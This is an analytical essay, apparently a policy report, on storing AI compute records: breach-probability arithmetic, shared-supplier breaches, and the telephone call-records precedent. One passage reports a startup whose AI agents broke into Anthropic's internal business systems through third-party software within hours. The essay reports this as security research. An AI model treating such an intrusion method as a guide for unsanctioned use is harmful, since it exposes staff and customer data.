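Avnet discovered the intrusion on September 26, 2025, but did not announce it, according to BornCity's *Electronics distributor Avnet confirms data leak (Sept. 2025)* (2025). It confirmed the theft only after BleepingComputer asked. The company told CRN that it was informing the affected customers and suppliers directly. The public learned of the case because the thief had set up a website to press Avnet for a ransom, which a foreign intelligence service would not have done.

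#### Other cases

Dell lost a much larger set of records in 2024. TechRound reported that someone with access to a portal for Dell's business partners had collected about 49 million customer records over three weeks. The records included names, physical addresses and details of the hardware each customer had bought. These fields are nearly the same as those in a chip register, though most of the purchases had nothing to do with AI.

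In 2026 several more companies in the supply chain reported attacks. The distribution company Wesco confirmed an incident in its cloud customer database, and a gang published what it claimed were 2.6 million records from it. Wesco did not believe sensitive customer data was at risk, according to SC Media's *Wesco investigates cybersecurity incident after data extortion group claims breach* (2026). The computer maker Asus told customers of its online store that an intruder had accessed order information, according to Wilson's *Asus warns customers of eshop data breach*. Delivery firms hold some of the same details, and a breach at CEVA Logistics exposed customers' delivery information in August, according to TechRadar's *The CEVA Logistics data breach is having major knock-on effects across Europe*.

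Other victims have not established, or not disclosed, whether they lost such records. The South African distributor Rectron was still investigating in July what the intruders had accessed, according to ITWeb's *ICT distributor Rectron suffers cyber attack* (2026). The electronics manufacturer Foxconn confirmed an attack on some of its factories. SecurityWeek reported that the gang behind it claimed to have 8 terabytes of files on projects for customers including Nvidia, Google and Dell, but Notebookcheck noted that Foxconn had not confirmed any loss of customer data. The server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise investigated hackers' claims in January 2025 and told Claims Journal (2025) that it had no evidence that customer information was involved.

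| Company | Date | Outage | Sales or customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell | April 2024 | None reported | Stolen |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise | January 2025 | None | No evidence of theft |
| Ingram Micro | July 2025 | About a week | No confirmed theft |
| Avnet | September 2025 | None | Stolen |
| Foxconn | 2026 | Some factories | No confirmed theft |
| Rectron | July 2026 | Some systems | Unknown |
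| Wesco | August 2026 | None | Customer database affected, extent disputed |
| Asus | 2026 | None reported | Intruder had access |

The confirmed losses of sales records came from different attacks than the ones that stopped work. Eight cases are too few to establish a pattern, but one is plausible, because a gang that locks a company's systems wants the company to notice, while someone copying a sales database does better undetected. Counting outages would therefore be a bad way to estimate how often thieves take compute records.

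The volume of stolen data is also a poor guide to what a breach exposed. An extortion group published 1.3 terabytes of files from a Dell platform for product demonstrations. Tech.co's *World Leaks Just Leaked 1.3 TB of Files* quotes Dell describing them as "primarily synthetic", or made up for testing. Avnet's attacker claimed to have the same amount of compressed data, and did have real sales records.

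### From weak security to a breach chance

The tests and incidents are some evidence about p, the yearly breach chance in the earlier calculations, but not enough to replace the illustrative figures. It helps to split it into three parts:

p = a × v × s

Here a is the chance that a capable attacker tries in a given year, v is the chance that the attacker finds a way in, and s is the chance of reaching the compute records before someone intervenes. SemiAnalysis's tests are evidence about v, and the dashboard case suggests that s can be high. Both are almost no help in estimating a.

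Suppose v and s are both 50% at a badly run GPU cloud. Then p is 1% if the chance of a serious attempt is 4% a year, and 10% if that chance is 40%. The example of three large and 47 small holders gave one of these breach chances to each group, so the same provider, with the same faults, could match either group. The tests make it more believable that many small clouds are poorly protected, but they can't show that such clouds are ten times as likely as large companies to be breached. The two clearest thefts of sales records were at Dell and Avnet, both very large companies.

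Counting known thefts doesn't narrow the range much. IDC's figures list five server makers: Dell, Super Micro, Lenovo, IEIT Systems and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. If the 2024 theft from Dell was the only theft of sales records at any of them from 2024 to 2026, the rate would be one theft in 15 company-years, or 6.7% per company per year. But with a single event, the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the count, is about 0.2% to 32%. The true number of thefts could also be higher, because a company may not know about a theft or may not be required to announce it.

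The past may also be a poor guide if AI is making attacks easier. Nanos and colleagues looked for signs of this in the number of newly published software flaws and, to their surprise, found no clear change in most of the statistics. But these statistics measure how many flaws people report, not how often thieves break in.

Better reporting would help more than further tests. If fifty holders had to tell a regulator about every theft of compute records, one year of reports could distinguish fairly well between a 1% and a 10% annual chance of a breach at each holder. If breaches were independent, the chance of two or fewer thefts in the year would be 98.6% at the lower rate and 11.2% at the higher one. The count would still leave out thefts that the holders failed to notice.

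## When many holders depend on the same supplier

Competing companies often buy the same software and rent the same storage, so an intruder who gets into a shared product can steal records from many of them at once. In such a *common-cause breach*, one flaw or one supplier's failure exposes many holders. The earlier calculations left out this risk because they treated breaches at different holders as independent, which made losing the whole set of records practically impossible with fifty equal holders.

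| Shared product | What holders use it for | What an intruder could get |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | Invoices, usage logs, backups | The files of every holder that stores them there |
| File-transfer software | Sending files to customers, auditors and officials | Whatever is on the server at the time |
| Customer database | Contacts, quotes, orders, support requests | Who is buying what, and who plans to |
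| Identity service | Logging staff in to other systems | A way into the systems behind the login |
| GPU software | Running AI chips and keeping customers apart | Usage data, and possibly customers' machines |

If a supplier stores the records itself, one intrusion may be enough to take them all. If the supplier only sells the software and each holder runs its own copy, a thief has to attack the holders one by one, but the same method works on every holder that hasn't installed a fix. SemiAnalysis found an Nvidia flaw of this kind at more than a dozen GPU clouds.

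### Adding the supplier to the arithmetic

Suppose a supplier has a yearly chance s of a breach that exposes all its customers' records, and each of n holders also has its own independent chance p. A record stays secret only if both the supplier and the holder get through the year safely. If the supplier serves every holder, the formulas become:

chance that a given record is exposed = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − p)

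chance of whole-set loss = s + (1 − s) × p^n

If s is 2% and the holders have no weaknesses of their own, all three measures of breach risk equal 2%. Fifty companies still hold records for their own customers, but a thief's odds are the same as with one register. The table adds each holder's own 2% chance of being breached. All the figures are illustrative.

| Fifty equal holders | At least one breach | Expected share exposed | Loss of at least half | Whole-set loss |
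|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared supplier | 63.6% | 2% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| One supplier serves half of them | 64.3% | 2.98% | 2% | Practically zero |
| One supplier serves all of them | 64.3% | 3.96% | 2% | 2% |
| Two suppliers serve half each | 65.0% | 3.96% | 3.96% | 0.04% |

A supplier that serves all fifty holders gives the same results as a central register that copies all fifty private files. If the supplier serves only half the holders, the whole set is safe again, but a thief who needs only half the files has a 2% chance of getting them.

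How evenly the records are divided also matters when holders share a supplier. In the earlier example, three large holders have 75% of the records and 47 small ones have the rest. A breach at a supplier that served only the three large holders could expose three quarters of the records. Counting the supplier's customers would understate that risk, because they are only three of the fifty holders.

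Reliability engineers have long dealt with the same problem in nuclear plants, where several backup pumps may share a design fault. Their "beta-factor" model assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components together. If each component fails with probability p, the chance that they all fail is roughly βp. For holders with a 2% chance of a breach each year, if 1% of breaches have a common cause, the chance of whole-set loss is about 0.02%, or one in 5,000 a year. That is far larger than the 10^−85 for fifty independent holders. It is also nearly the same for five holders as for fifty, so adding more than a handful does almost nothing to prevent whole-set loss unless the new ones avoid the shared product.

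Sharing a supplier can still be worth it. In the earlier example, the 47 small companies each had a 10% breach chance, and the expected share of all records exposed was 3.25%. If they move their files to one well-run cloud service with a 1% breach chance, and each company's separate chance falls to 2% because attackers can target only its staff logins, the expected share drops to about 1.5%. The move also adds a 1% chance of losing all the small companies' records together, a quarter of the total. Since each of the three large companies already had a 1% chance of losing that much, the yearly chance of such a loss rises only from about 3% to about 4%.

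### MOVEit, Snowflake and Salesloft Drift

In each of three campaigns between 2023 and 2025, attackers stole data from many organizations through a supplier those organizations shared. What failed was different each time, so what a careful customer could have done also differed.

MOVEit Transfer, made by Progress Software, is a program for sending large or sensitive files. Each customer usually runs it on its own server. On May 27, 2023, the Cl0p extortion gang began using a previously unknown flaw in the program to copy files from these servers. Progress published a warning and a fix on May 31, but by then the gang had already copied files from many of the servers. The security firm Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organizations and over 90 million affected people, based on breach notices, company filings and the gang's own list of victims.

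Many of those organizations had never bought MOVEit. The BBC, British Airways and the pharmacy chain Boots lost staff data because their payroll company, Zellis, used it. A cloud provider could lose compute records in the same way if its auditor, its lawyers or a government office received them through a vulnerable server.

In 2024 a group seeking ransoms used stolen passwords to log in to databases that customers rented from Snowflake, a cloud provider, and copied the contents. The group did not need a flaw in Snowflake's software. Investigators at Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, put the number of affected organizations at about 165, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* describes the 165 as organizations that had been notified of potential exposure, so fewer may have had data stolen.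 SecurityWeek's *AT&T Data Breach* links the campaign to the theft of call records for nearly all of AT&T's wireless customers.

The passwords came from computers that did not belong to Snowflake and were infected with infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins. Mandiant found no sign that the thieves had broken into Snowflake's corporate systems, according to CyberInsider's *Hackers target Snowflake customer instances for data theft and extortion*. Some of the passwords were several years old, and the accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

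Any customer could have changed its passwords and turned on the second check. But CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says* reports that Snowflake had left that choice to its customers and announced only after the thefts that it was working on a plan to require the check. The earliest known intrusion was on April 14, and by May 14 Mandiant had identified several victims among Snowflake's customers. A company that sees only its own break-in has little chance of spotting a common cause, and separate holders of compute records would have the same difficulty.

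The third campaign targeted customer databases, where a chip reseller would probably keep its sales records. Drift, an AI chatbot owned by the software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on company websites and passes on possible buyers. It needs access to the company's customer database, which is often run by Salesforce. Customers gave Drift this access through a token, which lets one program read another's data without a password. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how an intruder used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies between August 8 and at least August 18, 2025. The intruder queried records of customer accounts, possible sales, users and support requests. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

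The stolen tokens bypassed the login, so strong passwords gave no protection. The attack did not rely on a flaw in Salesforce's core software. Salesloft later reported that intruders had access to its code repository as early as March and then took the tokens from Drift's cloud systems. Salesloft and Salesforce canceled all of Drift's tokens on August 20. In an alert that day, Salesloft told customers to reconnect Drift and Salesforce but did not indicate that anyone had stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google published its warning six days later.

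Larsen and colleagues believe the intruder mainly wanted more credentials. After exporting the data, the intruder searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and Snowflake access tokens. One common-cause breach can therefore supply the logins for the next, so it is also doubtful that this year's breaches are independent of last year's.

| Campaign | Shared element | What failed | Organizations | What a customer could have done |
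|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOVEit, 2023 | File-transfer software | The supplier's code | More than 2,700 | Leave fewer files on the server, restrict who can connect |
| Snowflake, 2024 | Cloud databases | Customers' logins | About 165 potentially exposed | Change old passwords, require a second check |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | A chatbot connected to customer databases | The supplier's protection of its tokens | More than 700 potentially affected | Limit what the chatbot could read |

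Identity services carry a similar risk, because so many systems rely on them. In October 2023, Okta, which handles staff logins for thousands of companies, disclosed that an intruder had entered its customer support system. The intruder viewed files from 134 customers and used tokens from those files to take over login sessions at five of them. Okta later found that the intruder had also downloaded less sensitive data, the names and email addresses of all users of that support system.

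### How many customers one failure reaches

These campaigns usually reached a minority of the supplier's customers, whereas the arithmetic assumed that a breach exposes all of them. Snowflake had about 9,800 customers in spring 2024, so 165 is about 1.7% of them. Salesloft advertised more than 5,000 customers, which makes 700 roughly 14%.

Suppose a breach at the common supplier has a 14% chance of exposing each of the fifty holders, independently of the others. If the annual chance of a breach is still 2% for the supplier and for each holder, the expected share of records exposed is about 2.3% instead of 3.96%, and losing the whole set is again practically impossible. A breach at the supplier would expose the records of about seven holders.

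These percentages may be too low for compute records. The Snowflake thieves took whatever their stolen passwords opened, but an intelligence service that had broken into a supplier could start with the cloud providers and chip sellers on the supplier's customer list. Holders in the same business also tend to connect the same products in the same way, so a method that works on one of them is more likely to work on the others.

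Verizon's yearly study of data breaches gives an idea of how often suppliers are involved. The share of breaches involving a third party doubled from 15% to 30% in the 2025 edition, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) reports that it rose to 48% in the 2026 edition. That edition uses data from 2025, so it predates the more capable AI models of 2026.

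β counts only breaches that hit all the holders together, whereas the 48% figure includes any breach that involves a third party, even if it affects only one of that party's customers. It would therefore be wrong to use 48% as β. If β were 48%, fifty holders that each had a 2% annual chance of a breach would have a 0.96% annual chance of losing the whole set, about half that of a single register. The true β is probably much lower, but nobody has measured it for companies that hold compute records.

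### The intrusion at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the money and motive to protect itself well. In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup only a few months old, reported that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents went through sales, human resources and IT software from other companies. Cathedral says they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

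Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of these systems, but said the agents never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The intrusion did expose some customer contact and account details, according to eSecurity Planet's report that month. A spokesperson said in a statement that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

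Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and did not disclose all its testing. Cathedral replies that it took as little data as possible and worked within Anthropic's program for outside researchers. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours cover only the successful part of the test.

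If Anthropic's account is right, the case is stronger evidence of supplier risk than Cathedral's version alone, because the same attackers failed to break in directly and then succeeded through purchased software. Cathedral says it informed the suppliers, but neither company has named them publicly, so outsiders can't tell how many other customers had the same weakness. A cloud provider or chip seller that used the same sales software might have been open to the same attack.

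An earlier case in 2026 involved a longer chain of suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces unauthorized use of an Anthropic model to a breach at Mercor, a contractor that handles data for AI developers. It traces the Mercor breach to another at LiteLLM, whose software connects programs to AI models. A holder that checked only its direct suppliers would have missed LiteLLM.

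### The case for varied software

If shared products cause shared breaches, holders could use different ones. Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security specialists made this argument in *CyberInsecurity* (2003), a paper about Microsoft's dominance of office computing. They compared running nearly every computer on the same operating system to planting a farm with a single crop, which one disease can wipe out, and urged governments to encourage variety. According to a University of Cambridge article, the computer scientist Jon Crowcroft similarly warns that copies of the same data are all vulnerable if they share a flaw. He would spread encoded pieces of each file over varied systems, so that a thief would have to find and combine several.

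Using more than one supplier can greatly reduce the chance of losing every record if the products really are different. In the table above, replacing one supplier for all fifty holders with two that serve half each cuts that chance from 2% to 0.04%. The expected share exposed stays at 3.96%, and the chance of losing at least half of the records nearly doubles. Splitting the records among holders involves the same trade-offs, but here the number of suppliers matters more than the number of holders.

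Critics reply that variety is harder to maintain. An organization with three operating systems needs staff who understand all three and has three streams of urgent fixes to install. Falling behind on fixes is risky. In Verizon's 2026 edition, software flaws started 31% of breaches and were the most common way in for the first time in 19 years. Companies had more flaws to patch than the year before and could not patch them all. Suppose that splitting the market between two products weakens both, so that each has a 3% breach chance instead of 2%. Leaving aside the holders' own breaches, the expected share exposed rises from 2% to 3%, while the chance of losing the whole set falls from 2% to 0.09%. Variety would then increase expected harm if harm grew in proportion to the share stolen, but greatly reduce it if a thief needed the whole set.

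This cost falls mainly on an organization that runs several products at once. Fifty separate companies can use a variety of products between them while each runs only one and knows it well. Their cost would come from losing shared help, such as one set of security instructions that suits everybody, and from small companies having to give up the best-supported product.

Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell, argued in 2009 that the value of variety depends on the kind of attack. Some attacks exploit bad settings, some exploit software errors, and others abuse the trust one system places in another. The three campaigns fit these categories well. Snowflake's customers had bad settings, and one strict standard for all would have helped them more than a choice of databases. MOVEit had a software error that did not affect holders using a different product. The Drift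 attack abused the trust that customer databases placed in Drift, and the best protection was to give Drift less access.

Birman and Schneider preferred a single product with automatic variation, such as arranging each copy's memory differently so that an attack written for one copy fails on another. That keeps maintenance simple, but it protects only against certain errors. The MOVEit flaw let an intruder insert database commands into a web request, and that attack works however the memory is arranged.

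Products with different names may also share a weakness. In November 2026, researchers at Alt Security reported dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI assistants use other computer systems. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that suppliers had fixed the five flaws the researchers made public, but many of those reported privately were still unfixed. Two holders using AI assistants from different companies could therefore be open to similar attacks.

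To find out how independent its fifty holders are, a government would have to ask each one which companies store its compute records and which programs can read them. The answers would also need careful protection, since a thief could use them to find the supplier most worth attacking.

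## Telephone records: a case where storage stayed with private companies

The United States has already chosen between a government database and separate private files for telephone call records. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, used to keep its own copy of records that telephone companies held. Congress ended that arrangement in 2015 and left the records with the companies. Thieves have since stolen call records from several of these companies. This history is the closest thing to a real test of where to store compute records, because companies create both kinds of records in the course of business and a government wants to search them.

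### The NSA's copy

A call record gives the two phone numbers, the date and time, and the length of the call, but not what anyone said. In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush directed that these records be collected in bulk. *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value* (Landau and Lubin, 2020) describes how the program later came under a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. From May 2006, the court ordered some telephone companies to give the NSA all their call records every day. One of these orders, addressed to Verizon, became public in June 2013 through leaks by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

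The NSA's database was a central register copied from phone companies' records. In a speech on January 17, 2014 (The White House, *President Obama Speaks on U.S. Intelligence Programs*), Obama called it a consolidation of records that the companies already kept for business purposes. Officials told the Washington Post in February 2014 that the database included less than 30% of US call data, partly because it missed many mobile calls.

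After the leaks, Obama asked five former officials and law professors to review the program. In *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, Clarke, Morell and colleagues (2013) advised the government to stop storing the records and leave them with the telephone companies, or with a private third party if asking each company separately proved too slow. Officials would need a court order to search them. The group worried mainly that a future government would misuse the database, but it also warned that an outsider might break in and publish its contents.

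Obama accepted the goal but saw problems with both options. Relying on many companies might force them to change their procedures in ways that raised new privacy concerns. A third party with a single database would do the government's job at greater expense, with less legal clarity and perhaps less accountability.

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 left call records with the phone companies and let the NSA obtain them only under court orders for limited searches. The NSA's own copy shrank but did not disappear. Landau and Lubin report that about 40 orders a year produced hundreds of millions of records in 2016 and 2017. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it had deleted three years' worth of these records because of "technical irregularities", and by that September it had stopped collecting them. The legal authority expired in March 2020, but the companies still have their own files.

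### What officials said about the companies' security

At a Senate hearing three days before Obama's speech, Senator Chuck Grassley asked whether private companies could keep the records safe. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Report of the President's Review Group* (2015) shows that he pointed to recent thefts of customer data from the retailers Target and Neiman Marcus. He thought private storage might create as many privacy problems as it solved.

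Geoffrey Stone, a law professor in the group, answered that a government can do far more harm by abusing such data than a company can. He conceded that private storage had risks and that the telephone companies would rather not hold the data. His answer covered a government or company misusing its own files, but not a foreign government stealing files from a company. A foreign government with those files can do many of the things Stone feared from officials at home.

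When another senator raised the risk of hacking, Richard Clarke, a former White House security adviser in the group, replied that the NSA had itself just lost more than a million documents. He added that the companies already had the call records, so the group was suggesting nothing new, and that he knew of no case in which phone records stolen from a company had become public. The last point was weak evidence of safety, because a spy agency that steals call records has no reason to publish them. Clarke also believed that companies could keep hackers out, but admitted that most people did not take the necessary steps.

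Cass Sunstein, another member, told Jeffrey Rosen of The New Republic that the risks of private ownership "don't seem high". He noted that a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule already required companies to keep billing records for 18 months, for reasons unrelated to national security. That is a good reason to think the reform would add little risk, but it is much weaker evidence about how large the existing risk was.

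### The theft from AT&T

Ten years later, the thieves in the Snowflake campaign copied call and text records for nearly all of AT&T's wireless customers.

According to AT&T (2024), the records covered May 1 to October 31, 2022, and, for a very small number of customers, January 2, 2023. They listed the numbers that each phone had called or texted. They did not include names, but AT&T acknowledged that public online tools can often match a phone number to a name. They also did not include the content of calls or texts, or the time of each call, but some identified the cell towers involved, which give a phone's rough location. Grassley (2024) noted in a letter to the company that the files also contained the number of calls and texts and the total length of calls for a day or month.

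KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reported that the theft affected about 110 million people and that AT&T had protected the database with a username and password but no multi-factor authentication. The theft lasted from April 14 to April 25, 2024, although AT&T learned of it on April 19. The company told the public on July 12, after federal investigators asked it to delay the announcement.

About 110 million people is roughly a third of the US population, but the breach affected more people than that because every call has two ends. If AT&T serves a third of all phones and people call one another without regard to company, the chance that neither end of a call is on AT&T is (2/3)², or 44%. A thief who stole AT&T's records would therefore get records of the other 56% of the country's calls for the period.

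The stolen data's cash value seems to have been modest. Wired reported that AT&T paid a hacker about $370,000 to delete it, or about a third of a cent per person. The data could be worth far more to a spy agency. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that the FBI believed the data included its agents' call logs, and that the FBI had tried to protect the identities of informants who might appear in them.

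The stolen files were probably an extra copy. Mark Burnett, a security consultant quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, observed that the stolen database was not one of AT&T's main ones. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked AT&T why it had kept such detailed records for so long and why it had put them on an outside company's analytics service (U.S. Senate, 2024). Counting holders would miss this risk, because AT&T was still one holder after it uploaded the files, even though thieves then had a second place to find them.

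Deleting old records would have helped a great deal. When the theft began, about nine tenths of the main six-month period was already more than 18 months in the past, beyond the FCC's minimum retention period. The Review Group had suggested that Congress could require companies to keep call records for up to two years. Under a two-year rule, AT&T would still have held all the stolen records. The USA FREEDOM Act contained no such requirement, but a government that gives up its own copy may be tempted to impose one to keep the private copy available to officials.

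AT&T told US regulators that it did not expect the breach to have a material effect on its finances. In 2025 it agreed to pay $177 million to settle lawsuits over this theft and another data leak, including $28 million for the call records. The $28 million comes to about 25 cents for each person affected, or roughly two hours of the company's revenue. Customers, and perhaps FBI informants, bore most of the remaining harm.

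### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government. Gallagher (2026) writes in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the group breached at least nine large US telephone and broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. Its targets included the phones of senior politicians, among them Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate.

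In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US cyber defense agency, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records from several companies. They had also intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about wiretaps that US courts had approved.

Published counts of the victims differ because they measure different things:

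| What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|
| US telephone and broadband companies breached | At least 9 |
| US organizations of all kinds breached, according to the FBI in August 2025 | At least 200 |
| Organizations that the FBI notified of the hackers' interest | About 600 |

The hackers may not have breached every organization the FBI notified, or taken call records in every breach. According to news reports, they took call data on more than a million people, many of them in the Washington area. That is about a hundredth of the number in the AT&T theft. The Salt Typhoon hackers were after particular people, so the amount of data they took is a poor measure of the harm.

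The companies' defenses also varied. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that T-Mobile's security team noticed the intrusion early, after months of looking for suspicious activity. Its security chief and three colleagues then cut the cable of a compromised system at a data center in Bellevue, Washington. T-Mobile largely avoided a wider breach. Advocates of separate storage would hope for this result, because the hackers' success at other companies did not give them T-Mobile's files.

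But separate files are little protection against one attacker with enough time to go after all of them. In the earlier example of fifty holders, each with an independent 2% chance of a breach in a year, the chance that nine or more would be breached in the same year is about one in 1.6 million. Over two years, it is about one in 7,000. The real breaches were clearly not independent, even though the companies had separate networks and security teams. A spy agency that wants a whole industry's records is a common cause of breaches, even if the holders share no supplier.

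The government had some warning. CISA commissioned a report, completed in June 2022, that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telephone networks, and withheld it from the public for four years. The privacy group EPIC obtained it through a lawsuit. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon breaches. That is possible but far from certain, because Gallagher's sources say the hackers used one weakness named in the report, in an old system that connects telephone networks, for some early reconnaissance but not to break in. Standards would have needed to cover much more than that system to prevent the breaches.

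### Systems built for official access

The theft of wiretap information revealed a danger that ordinary billing records do not pose. A 1994 US law requires telephone companies to design their networks so that officials with a court order can listen to a customer's calls. Anyone who gets into the systems that handle these orders can learn whom the government is watching. A Chinese intelligence officer who found a colleague's number there could warn the colleague to stop using that phone, and perhaps to leave the country.

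Intruders had used such systems before, in 2004 and 2005, when they took over the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Ericsson had included these functions in the equipment it supplied. Vodafone was not using them, but the intruders switched them on.

The government's own systems can fail in much the same way. In February 2026 the FBI found signs of an intruder in a system that held surveillance records. The Associated Press, citing a notice to Congress, reported that the system was unclassified. It contained the results of court-approved tracking of whom suspects called and who called them, and personal details of people under investigation. The intruder reportedly got around the FBI's defenses through a commercial internet provider's vendor systems. The Wall Street Journal reported that investigators suspected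 hackers linked to the Chinese government.

A system like this covers far fewer people than a telephone company's billing files, but the FBI has already picked them out, so a thief doesn't have to search through millions of ordinary customers. The case also weakens the claim that sensitive records are safe once the government holds them, particularly because the intruders reportedly got in through a supplier. It is not evidence of how well the NSA would have protected its much larger database. No theft of the NSA's bulk call records by outsiders has become public, although in 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the agency.

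A government that leaves compute records with cloud providers would face the same danger if it built a way to search them. Suppose officials suspect that a company is a front for a smuggler but don't know where it rents its chips. If there are fifty providers, officials may have to send the name to all of them. If each has a 2% yearly chance of a breach that exposes such requests, the chance that at least one leaks the name within a year is again 63.6%. If the government held the records in one register, officials could look up the company without telling anyone. Leaving the records with separate providers can therefore expose the government's requests to more breaches, and those requests may be more sensitive than the records themselves.

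### What the reform changed

Telephone companies kept their records for billing and other purposes both before and after Congress's 2015 reform, so the thieves in the AT&T and Salt Typhoon breaches could have taken the same files if the NSA's program had continued. The breaches would show that the reform was a mistake only if the companies would have deleted those records without it.

Suppose three equal telephone companies each have a 10% yearly chance of a breach, and the NSA has a 2% chance. These figures are illustrative and rest on the same assumptions as before. For simplicity, the example also ignores calls that appear in two companies' files.

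| Arrangement | At least one breach | Expected share exposed | Whole-set loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies keep records, NSA has a full copy | 28.6% | 11.8% | 2.1% |
| Companies keep records, NSA has no copy | 27.1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| NSA has the only copy | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The reform was a move from the first row toward the second, which lowers all three risks. The expected share falls only slightly because most of the exposure comes from the companies' own files. The actual change was probably even smaller because the NSA's copy was incomplete. People who see the later breaches as an argument for central storage are comparing the second row with the third, an option that neither Congress nor the Review Group was considering.

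The reform could have raised the risk indirectly if it had led companies to keep records longer, or to build new systems for answering the NSA's requests that thieves then broke into. There is no public evidence that either happened in the AT&T or Salt Typhoon cases, and the wiretapping requirement was two decades older than the reform.

The breaches count heavily against Sunstein's view that private storage carried little risk. The companies had large security budgets and long experience with official secrets, yet one of them protected about 110 million people's records with only a password. The example's 0.1% chance of losing the whole set without an NSA copy also looks too low after Salt Typhoon, because those breaches were not independent.

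### How compute records differ

Call records are easier to combine than compute records. Every telephone company identifies customers by phone number, so a thief with files from AT&T and Verizon can join them at once. A chipmaker's file may list serial numbers, a data center's may list racks, and a cloud provider's may list a customer under a subsidiary's name. These differences give some protection against a thief who steals from several holders. A government that required all holders to use the same format and customer numbers would make its own searches easier but remove that protection.

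Compute records are also much smaller than telephone records. AT&T noticed the intruder after five days and had a chance to interrupt the theft because the copying went on for 11. A cloud provider with 100 large customers might fit its customer list in a single spreadsheet, which a thief could copy in seconds. If that provider also took five days to notice, it would be too late to protect any of the list.

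Some compute records keep their value longer than call records do. The record of a call from 2022 may still reveal an informant, but most old calls interest nobody. A record of a chip's location remains useful until the chip moves, which may not happen for several years. Usage logs probably lose their value faster, although a long series of them could reveal how a developer's computing has grown.

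Deleting records is harder for a cloud provider than for a telephone company in one respect. Many phone customers pay a flat monthly price, so the company does not need call records to bill them. A cloud provider that charges by the chip-hour needs usage records at least until the customer has paid and the time for disputes has passed. It could then delete the hourly details and keep only the totals.

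The companies holding the records also differ. Three companies serve most US mobile customers, and all of them can afford a security team like T-Mobile's. The largest cloud providers can too, but many small GPU clouds and chip resellers probably could not spend months searching their networks for a hidden intruder. But a breach at one of these small companies would expose much less than the AT&T theft did.

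The NSA could give up its database because the telephone companies already had the records it wanted. Companies also already have sales and rental records for AI chips, but the location checks in the Chip Security Act would produce new records, which would be a new target for attackers wherever they were stored.

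## Arrangements between one register and many private files

A government that leaves compute records with private companies can still set rules for protecting them, and it can search the records without copying them all into one database. The table compares five arrangements, including two versions of the one that uses certified custodians. Its figures come from the earlier example of three large companies and 47 small ones. The large companies together hold 75% of the records, and each has a 1% yearly chance of a breach. The small ones share the other 25%, and each has a 10% chance. Any new database, government or private, has a 2% chance. The figures are illustrative, and breaches are assumed to be independent.

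| Arrangement | At least one breach | Expected share exposed | Whole-set loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register added to private files | 99.3% | 5.2% | 2% |
| Private files that officials query on demand | 99.3% | 3.25% | Practically zero |
| Five certified custodians, companies keep copies | 99.4% | 5.2% | Practically zero |
| Five certified custodians, companies delete their copies | 9.6% | 2% | Practically zero |
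| Names and usage kept by different holders (complete records only) | 2% | 0.065% | Practically zero |
| Private files under a security floor | 77% | 1.5% | Practically zero |

### What one break-in yields

When companies keep their own files and also send records to a register, a thief who gets into the register takes everything in it, and a thief who gets into a company still takes that company's files. The register also creates two new ways in, through the connections that fifty companies use to send their records and the accounts that officials use to search them.

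**Queries on demand.** Officials send questions to the companies and get only the answers, so a break-in at one company yields only that company's files. The request system adds another way to break in, and like the wiretap systems at telephone companies, it can show a thief whom officials are investigating.

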